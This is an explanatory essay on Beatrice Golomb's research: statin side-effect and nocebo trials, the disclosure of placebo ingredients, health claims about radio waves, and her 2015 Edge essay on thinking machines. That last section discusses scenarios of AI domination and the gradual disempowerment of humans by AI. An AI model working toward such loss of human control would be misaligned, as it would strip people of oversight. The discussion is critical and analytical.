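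Surveys of whole populations can show how common side effects are, and they produce high figures. *Communicating statin evidence* cites one in which muscle pain was 50% more common among American statin users than among non-users, equivalent to one extra case for every 19 users. But the drug may not have caused all of these extra cases, because people on statins are older and less healthy than people who aren't, and they know what they are taking.

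In a 2008 review with Evans, Golomb also gave a reason to expect real harm from statins, arguing that many of their side effects come from their effects on mitochondria. Statins block an enzyme near the start of the chain of reactions that makes cholesterol and several other substances, including coenzyme Q10, the compound she later gave to Gulf War veterans. A statin could therefore both reduce a cell's energy supply and increase oxidative stress. People whose mitochondria were already weak would be most at risk. Since statins also have antioxidant effects, the same drug might help some patients and harm others.

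Laboratory work supports parts of this. According to *Mitochondrial Effects of Common Cardiovascular Medications*, fat-soluble statins such as simvastatin impaired mitochondria from rat muscle in several ways, while pravastatin was much less toxic. *High-dose atorvastatin therapy progressively decreases skeletal muscle mitochondrial respiratory capacity in humans* reported that eight weeks on 80 mg of atorvastatin a day, the highest dose doctors prescribe, cut the capacity of muscle mitochondria by 30 to 38%. Montor (2026), in *Des décennies d'interrogations levées sur un effet secondaire douloureux des statines*, describes newer research that traces statin muscle pain to calcium leaking inside muscle cells. Both mechanisms could operate, but a doctor can't use them to work out how many patients' muscle pain comes from the drug. Trials of coenzyme Q10 for statin muscle pain have given conflicting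 results.

### The nocebo evidence

The main evidence against Golomb's view comes from the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which pools the individual records of large statin trials. In 2022 it reported on muscle symptoms in 19 double-blind trials with almost 124,000 participants. Over a typical follow-up of more than four years, 27.1% of people on statins had muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6% of those on placebo. Nearly all of the excess came in the first year, when it amounted to about 11 cases per 1,000 people. Even in that year, statins caused only about one in 15 of the muscle complaints among people taking them.

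In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (2026), Reith, Blackwell and colleagues then used the same trials to check 66 other side effects listed on statin labels. They found a significant excess for four: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the urine, and swelling. Each increase was small, at most about one extra case per 1,000 people a year. They found no significant excess of memory loss, depression, disturbed sleep or fatigue, and called on regulators to revise the labels.

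A comment in the Danish medical journal Ugeskriftet presented these results as support for a considerable nocebo effect, meaning symptoms caused by expecting harm. Comparing a statin with a placebo cannot quite establish that, because if both groups ache equally, the cause may be expectation or age. Separating the two requires a third condition in which people take no pill.

The SAMSON trial, published in 2020, enrolled 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. Over a year, in random order, each spent four months on 20 mg of atorvastatin, four on placebo and four with no tablets, and rated their symptoms daily out of 100. The average score was 8.0 without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. Compared with no tablets, scores rose by 7.4 points on placebo and 8.3 on the statin, so the increase on placebo was about 90% of the increase on the statin. Half the participants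 went back to statins afterwards.

A larger British trial, StatinWISE, recruited 200 people who had stopped statins, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle symptoms. Participants alternated between two-month periods of atorvastatin and placebo. *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* reports average muscle symptom scores of 1.68 out of 10 on the statin and 1.85 on placebo. The plausible range for the true difference ran from 0.36 points lower on the statin to 0.14 points higher.

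Golomb has two standing objections to large trials as evidence of safety. The first is that trials tend to leave out frail people and those with several illnesses, and patients who have had trouble with a statin seldom volunteer to take one again. Some trials also screened people with the drug itself. In the Heart Protection Study, the largest in the pool, everyone took simvastatin for several weeks before random assignment, and more than a third of those who started it were never assigned. Feeling unwell on the drug would have been one of many reasons for dropping out. Her second objection is that trials designed to count heart attacks record milder harms poorly. Golomb notes in her *Curriculum Vitae* that she withdrew from a 2013 National Lipid Association position paper on statin side effects because it "did not meet my standards for rigor or impartiality".

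The objection about recording has some force against the 2026 analysis. Four of its 19 placebo-controlled trials, with 38% of the participants, recorded only serious events or serious events plus a selected few others. Those trials would rarely have recorded someone feeling a little more tired on the stairs. Reith and colleagues answer that each trial treated its two groups alike, so incomplete recording cannot favour either. Equal treatment does prevent that bias, but a trial that misses half the cases in both groups will also report only half the true excess. Golomb asked every participant in her trial about energy, and the pooled finding on fatigue does not rule out an effect as small as the one she found.

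The objection about who takes part is weaker. Only 28% of the pooled participants were women, but they numbered 34,533, about a hundred times as many as in Golomb's trial. More important, SAMSON and StatinWISE recruited the kind of people she says trials miss, and asked all of them about their symptoms. If statin symptoms faded slowly enough to carry over into the placebo months, they would also have carried over into SAMSON's months without tablets, but participants felt much better in those months. The two trials do not completely rule out her view. They used a quarter of the highest dose, excluded people whose blood tests showed signs of serious muscle damage, and were too small to detect a few people with genuine statin reactions among many with nocebo symptoms. They also did not test memory.

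How much the side effects matter depends on what patients gain from statins. In UC San Diego's *Statins Shown to Cause Fatigue*, Golomb argued that side effects should weigh most for groups in whom statins had not been shown to lengthen life, including most people without heart disease, women, and people over 70 or 75. In the Trialists' 2015 analysis, however, statins cut deaths by about a tenth in both women and men. LabOnline's *Statins reduce heart attack and stroke risk in older people* confirms that major trials had included too few older people. STAREE, a trial of atorvastatin in healthy people aged 70 and over, has since supplied better evidence. The Medical Letter's *Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults* (2026) reports 30% fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events over about six years. But Gesund.at's *Primärprävention jenseits der 70* (2026) adds that the trial found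 no evidence of fewer deaths, less dementia or less disability, so older people could reasonably disagree about whether the results favour taking a statin.

Overstating the side effects also harms patients. Reith and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 200,000 people in Britain stopped taking statins in the six months after widely publicised claims that a fifth of users had side effects. They estimate that this would eventually lead to 2,000 to 6,000 avoidable heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

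### What is in a placebo

The nocebo trials rely on the placebo being chemically inert. That is a safe assumption for a capsule of ordinary filler, since a few hundred milligrams of cellulose or lactose is unlikely to cause muscle pain. But readers can judge this only if they know what the capsule contained. In a 1995 letter to Nature, Golomb objected that researchers treated placebos as inert without saying what was in them.

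Fifteen years later, Golomb and her colleagues checked how often papers on clinical trials named the ingredients of their placebos. No regulations govern the composition of placebos, as Golomb, Erickson and colleagues point out in *What's in placebos* (2010). They reviewed the randomized placebo-controlled trials published in 2008 and 2009 in four leading English-language journals of general and internal medicine. According to Global Family Doctor's *Placebo composition uncertain*, 8.2% of trials of pills named the ingredients, compared with 26.7% of trials of injections and other treatments. Steven Novella, a neurologist who had often written about placebos, admitted in The NESS's *What's In Placebos?* (2010) that he had always assumed placebo pills were literally sugar.

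An active ingredient in a placebo can bias a trial's result in either direction. Fierce Biotech quotes the paper's example of olive oil and corn oil, which researchers have used as placebos in trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Both oils can lower cholesterol themselves. If a drug lowers it by 30 points and the oil by 10, the drug will appear to lower it by only 20. A harmful placebo makes the drug look better than it is. Critics said this happened in REDUCE-IT, a 2018 trial in which a purified fish oil cut heart attacks, strokes and related events by a quarter. Its placebo was mineral oil, and LDL cholesterol rose by about 10% in the people who took it. Because the investigators had named the ingredient, reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration could examine its effect, and they thought the oil could explain only a small part of the benefit.

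The 2010 study shows how rarely researchers disclosed what their placebos contained. It did not analyse any pills, so it does not show how often the contents affected results. The distortion is probably negligible in most trials of small tablets, but it is a more serious possibility when people swallow grams of oil or when a placebo has to imitate a strong taste or smell.

Reporting rules have moved only partway toward requiring disclosure of placebo ingredients. The 2025 version of CONSORT, the checklist that many medical journals ask researchers to follow when reporting trials, called for enough detail about the treatment and the comparator to replicate them. Taken strictly, that covers a placebo's ingredients, but the item does not name them. TIDieR-Placebo, a supplementary checklist for placebos, has been more explicit since 2020. Its development was led by Jeremy Howick, one of Golomb's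 co-authors on the 2010 study. *Placebo*, a viewpoint in JAMA Internal Medicine, argued that withholding the ingredients falls short of basic scientific rigour.

Later audits suggest that practice has changed little, at least in herbal medicine, where treatments are hardest to imitate. *Placebo design in WHO-registered trials of Chinese herbal medicine need improvements* examined the registry entries of 363 trials, which are often briefer than the published papers. It found that 46 (12.7%) gave the placebo's composition and two mentioned testing whether the placebo was pharmacologically inert. *Qualified placebo for trials of herbal medicine treatment in rare diseases?* audited about 50 trials and found none that mentioned such a test.

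## The Edge essays and her 2015 answer on thinking machines

Golomb took several ideas from her medical research to general readers through Edge.org, a website run by the literary agent John Brockman. Each January from 1998 to 2018, Brockman published answers from scientists, writers and artists to a single question, and most of the later sets became books. Golomb's *Curriculum Vitae* first mentions Edge in 2005, when she was an invited nominator for its prize in computational science. She then answered seven of the annual questions:

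| Year in her CV | Edge's question | Subject of her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | What are you optimistic about? | Reforming scientific and medical publishing through the internet |
| 2007 | What have you changed your mind about? | Teaching people to reason from evidence |
| 2011 | What scientific concept would improve everybody's cognitive toolkit? | The "dece(i)bo effect" |
| 2012 | What is your favorite deep, elegant or beautiful explanation? | Obesity and diabetes as cells' adaptation to a toxic world |
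| 2014 | What scientific idea is ready for retirement? | Psychogenic illness |
| 2015 | What do you think about machines that think? | "Will we recognize it when it happens?" |
| 2017 | What scientific term or concept ought to be more widely known? | Effect modification |

On Edge, Golomb coined "dece(i)bo", from "deceive" and "placebo", for the use of a familiar term without checking the assumptions behind it. "Placebo" is one such term. In 2014 she criticized psychogenic illness, the diagnosis doctors give when they think the mind is producing physical symptoms. Some had applied it to Gulf War veterans.

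### "Will we recognize it when it happens?"

Edge's 2015 question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, drew 186 answers totaling about 131,500 words. In his introduction, Brockman cited Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He asked contributors to set aside science fiction and the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

Golomb's answer fills three pages of the book. The "it" in her title refers to technology's domination or destruction of humanity. She does not discuss whether machines can think or how anyone would know.

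Her Edge answer begins with the familiar fear that a "superintelligence" "might enslave or annihilate mankind". She thinks such a machine could be built in many ways, and that someone could then give it a "supremacy imperative", a drive to dominate. To show how far machines have already come, she points out that evolution equipped people to tell men's faces from women's, yet computers "bested us" at it a quarter of a century before she wrote. She doesn't name the program, SexNet, or say that she helped build it. Since then, she writes, countless people have supplied more of the components, such as GPS, drones and deep neural networks.

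The essay takes its title from its next claim. Whenever a computer masters something, people get used to it and raise the standard for what counts as intelligence. Golomb thinks they may get used to technology's advance towards supremacy in the same way and fail to notice it, "as each incremental encroachment is taken for granted".

She then asks whether this has to lie in the future at all. That depends on what counts, and she breaks the matter into four questions:

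1. **How far removed must the human input be before people blame the technology?** If it need not be removed at all, the danger is older than digital computers. People were already worrying about whose finger was on the nuclear button, and Tom Lehrer was writing songs about it.
2. **How clear must the line between person and machine be?** Glasses, hearing aids, pacemakers and artificial legs already blur it. Golomb extends the idea to weapons, counting a suicide bomber's belt as a "wearable" and the smallpox used against Native Americans as an "implantable".
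3. **Must the machine intend the harm?** Humanity's downfall might instead be a by-product.
4. **Must everyone be killed or enslaved?** She gives this question no separate answer, but her remaining examples concern harm to some people and not others.

Golomb says that the potential for disaster "remains clear" even on the strictest answer to all four, though she gives no further argument for this. She spends most of the rest of the essay on two kinds of harm without intent, subjugation and bodily injury. On subjugation, she argues that multitudes of people mine minerals for devices, design them, program them and sell them, so an impartial observer could fairly ask "which is master, and who slave?" On bodily injury, she holds that industrial chemicals and electromagnetic fields from technology are already causing widespread disease, and that they do the most damage to the most gifted people.

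### Would people notice?

Her opening example is weaker than she made it sound, because the 1990 paper claimed only that SexNet did as well as people. But machines have since overtaken people at many tasks, so her argument depends little on this example.

Golomb's step from intelligence to supremacy is harder to defend. She is right that the standard for machine intelligence keeps moving. Computer scientists call this the "AI effect", and Pamela McCorduck, another of the 2015 contributors, had described it decades earlier in her history of the field. But people who decide that chess doesn't require real intelligence still know that the computer won. They may also have had good reason to change their view of chess. The psychologist Christopher Chabris pointed out in his own Edge answer that chess programs beat people by working in an entirely different way, so the changed standard partly reflects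 a discovery about chess.

Doing a task better than people also doesn't give a machine authority over them. The economist Richard Thaler thought fears of a computer takeover "premature" and was more troubled by how rarely people hand over decisions that machines make better. Psychologists had known for more than forty years that a simple statistical formula predicts job performance better than an interview does, yet employers had barely changed how they hire, because interviewers trust their own judgement. Thaler's evidence suggests that people readily notice when machines threaten their own role, and that they can resist for decades.

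Golomb's former laboratory head drew a hopeful lesson from much the same history that she used. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter*, Sejnowski (2015) recalled that networks of the 1980s had a few hundred model neurons and a single hidden layer. By 2015 they had up to 12 layers and billions of connections, and they were the best programs for recognising objects. He based his expectations for the future on chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people trained with chess programs and the standard of human play rose. Magnus Carlsen, a boy from a small Norwegian town, reached the highest rating in history, 2,882. A commercial program was then rated about 3,303. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the program would take about 92% of the points in a match with him.

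Chess shows that people who are outclassed by machines don't always lose out, but it is a special case. Spectators and players want to see people compete, however strong the programs are, while an employer who needs accounts checked has no such preference for people.

Ten years later, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) described in much more detail how people might lose control without a machine seizing it. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces. If AI can do these jobs better or more cheaply, competition will push firms and states to use it, because those that hold back will lose ground. Institutions then have less reason to look after the people they no longer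 need. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

Like Golomb, Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could happen without a malicious machine and could be hard to see, since an economy can grow quickly while people's influence over it shrinks. In Golomb's essay, people fail to stop it because they have grown used to each step. But Kulveit and colleagues allow that people might see what is happening and still be unable to prevent it, because the companies that profit can use their money to shape laws and public opinion. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone else, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

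Their explanation fits the history of industrial harm better than hers does. In 1925, public health scientists warned a US government conference that lead in petrol would slowly poison people. Manufacturers kept selling it, and the United States didn't ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Some people saw the danger from the start but lacked the power to act on it. Golomb usually blames money when a harm goes unrecognised. Her lectures have included "Stacking the deck: How conflict of interest advantages identification of benefit over harm" and, in June 2015, "Taking down the enemy: The industry (et al) playbook". Her Edge answer would have been stronger if it had included this argument.

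The objection to both versions is that societies react to change. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. People interpret a new technology, argue over it and organise against it, and their expectations can change events before it arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank. He thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from conflict over the approach of powerful AI, as well as from the AI itself. This criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance and explain why it might fail. It is more damaging to Golomb, whose argument depends on people not noticing. The 2015 collection is awkward for her argument, since Brockman chose its subject because prominent people were already warning about AI.

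One version of her claim is still plausible. People could worry loudly about superintelligence in general yet accept each particular product without much thought, and so hand over control without anyone ever deciding to. Finding out whether this is happening requires measurement. Golomb proposed no test for it, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

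### What relaxing the definitions does

Golomb's third question, about intent, is the most useful of the four. A machine could ruin people without intending to, and anyone watching only for malice would miss it. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, from the same Edge collection, the writer Sam Harris made a related point by imagining a superhuman machine that "behaved exactly as intended" and asking what would happen to everyone whose work it took over. Dropping the requirement of intent therefore doesn't change the subject, because the danger still comes from what very capable machines do.

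But without the first two requirements, technology is to blame even when a person presses the button, and every weapon qualifies, including a club. A suicide belt has no intelligence and chooses nothing, and smallpox is a virus that people spread deliberately. These examples show that people kill each other with whatever is available, but they aren't evidence for or against a takeover by superintelligent machines.

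The problem gets worse when Golomb relaxes all the conditions together, because a looser definition is easier to satisfy and less informative. By the end, she needs only "technology harms some people, through human action, without meaning to" to conclude that humanity "may be in that process as we speak". This loose claim is certainly true, but it was also true of coal smoke in Victorian London, and it can't support the strict claim she began with. Her reasoning is close to the mistake she had named on Edge four years earlier, in which people use a familiar word, here "technology", without checking the assumptions behind it.

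Her remarks on subjugation fall between the two. The hours people spend on machines don't show who is in charge, since farmers also spend their lives tending wheat without being ruled by it. Golomb partly concedes this when she adds that technology serves people in return. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly wrote on Edge that year that people who label their cat pictures online are in effect working for Google's computers. She took it as a sign of how much help the machines still needed. A better test is whether people or machines prevail when they conflict, and whether people could stop the work if they chose to. By that test, a miner or programmer in 2015 answered to an employer and customers, all of them human. Kulveit and colleagues describe how that might change.

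### Is technology already making people ill?

Golomb has since pursued the essay's medical claim. In June 2015 she spoke in San Francisco on "electrohypersensitivity", the name some people give to symptoms they attribute to electromagnetic fields. In 2018 she joined the scientific advisory board of Physicians for Safe Technology, and she later lectured on 5G and on the health effects of non-ionizing radiation. Her CV, which runs to late 2025, lists no further essay or talk on artificial intelligence.

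She wrote on Edge that chemicals from making, using and discarding technology, together with electromagnetic exposure, are "substantive contributors" to an "explosion" of oxidative stress. She linked this to cancer, neurodegenerative disease, obesity, autoimmune disease, autism and chronic illness with many symptoms. She had proposed the same mechanism for Gulf War veterans and here applied it to whole populations. She gave no figures for any of these conditions, and the evidence for the two kinds of exposure is so unequal that they shouldn't be treated together.

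She has a case about chemicals. The Health Effects Institute, a US research organisation, attributed about 8 million deaths in 2021 to air pollution, and oxidative stress is one of the ways polluted air injures the lungs and heart. Much of that pollution comes from vehicles, power stations and factories, though a large part is smoke from household cooking fires. But anyone arguing that humans are in decline also has to count technology's benefits. World life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to about 73 in 2023, and technology contributed greatly to that rise.

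The evidence on radio waves is much less favourable to her. Phones and transmitters give off radiation too weak to break chemical bonds, and its only well-established effect on the body is slight heating. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed it as "possibly carcinogenic", a category for limited evidence, so Golomb wasn't alone in her concern when she wrote. The World Health Organization has since commissioned a series of systematic reviews, in which researchers gather every study that meets set criteria and grade the evidence as a whole.

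Ken Karipidis and colleagues published the main review of human studies on cancer in 2024, covering 63 papers with participants from 22 countries. Mobile phone users had no more brain tumours than other people, even after ten or more years of use, and the reviewers had moderate confidence in that result. Brain cancer rates have also stayed roughly flat in countries with good records, while mobile phones went from rare to almost universal.

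A second review, by Felix Meyer and colleagues (2024), examined laboratory experiments in animals and cells on whether radio waves cause oxidative stress, the mechanism she proposed. The results conflicted, and most of the experiments had serious weaknesses, so the reviewers rated the evidence as very uncertain. Her hypothesis remains possible, but this evidence falls far short of showing that radio waves contribute substantially to an epidemic of disease.

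The best evidence on her side comes from rats. Meike Mevissen and colleagues (2025) had high confidence that exposure increased one kind of brain tumour and one kind of heart tumour in male rats. In one of the main experiments, the US National Toxicology Program exposed rats to roughly 20 to 75 times the whole-body limit for the public, for about nine hours a day over two years. The exposed males also lived longer than the unexposed ones, which makes the result hard to apply to people. A group of scientists who favour stricter limits replied in 2025 that the WHO reviews were too flawed to give any assurance of safety.

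Researchers have also tested electrohypersensitivity directly, by switching a transmitter on or off without telling volunteers whether it was on. A 2010 review of 46 such experiments, with 1,175 people who considered themselves sensitive, found no reliable evidence that they could detect the field or that it caused their symptoms. Many felt ill during sham exposure, which points to the nocebo effect. The tests were short, so they can't rule out a disease that takes years to develop.

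Golomb's most speculative claim is that these exposures "selectively" strike "the best and brightest". She reasons that brains with more connections and activity need more energy, so anything that damages mitochondria should hurt them first. By this argument, the rise of superintelligent computers may already have harmed people who might have been superintelligent themselves. As evidence, she says others have noticed the same pattern in autism and in chronic illness with many symptoms.

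The pattern is doubtful. In US monitoring data for 2022, about 40% of the eight-year-olds with autism whose test results were known had an intellectual disability. Some genetic variants linked to autism are also weakly linked to more years of education, but that concerns inherited risk, not injury by chemicals or radio waves. Surveys of Gulf War veterans found more illness among enlisted troops than among officers, though the two groups may have had different exposures.

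It isn't clear that more capable brains use more energy, either. In 1988 the psychologist Richard Haier and colleagues measured glucose use in the brains of eight volunteers as they worked through a difficult reasoning test, and those who scored higher used less. Eight people are too few to prove much, and results from later studies are mixed and depend partly on how hard the task is.
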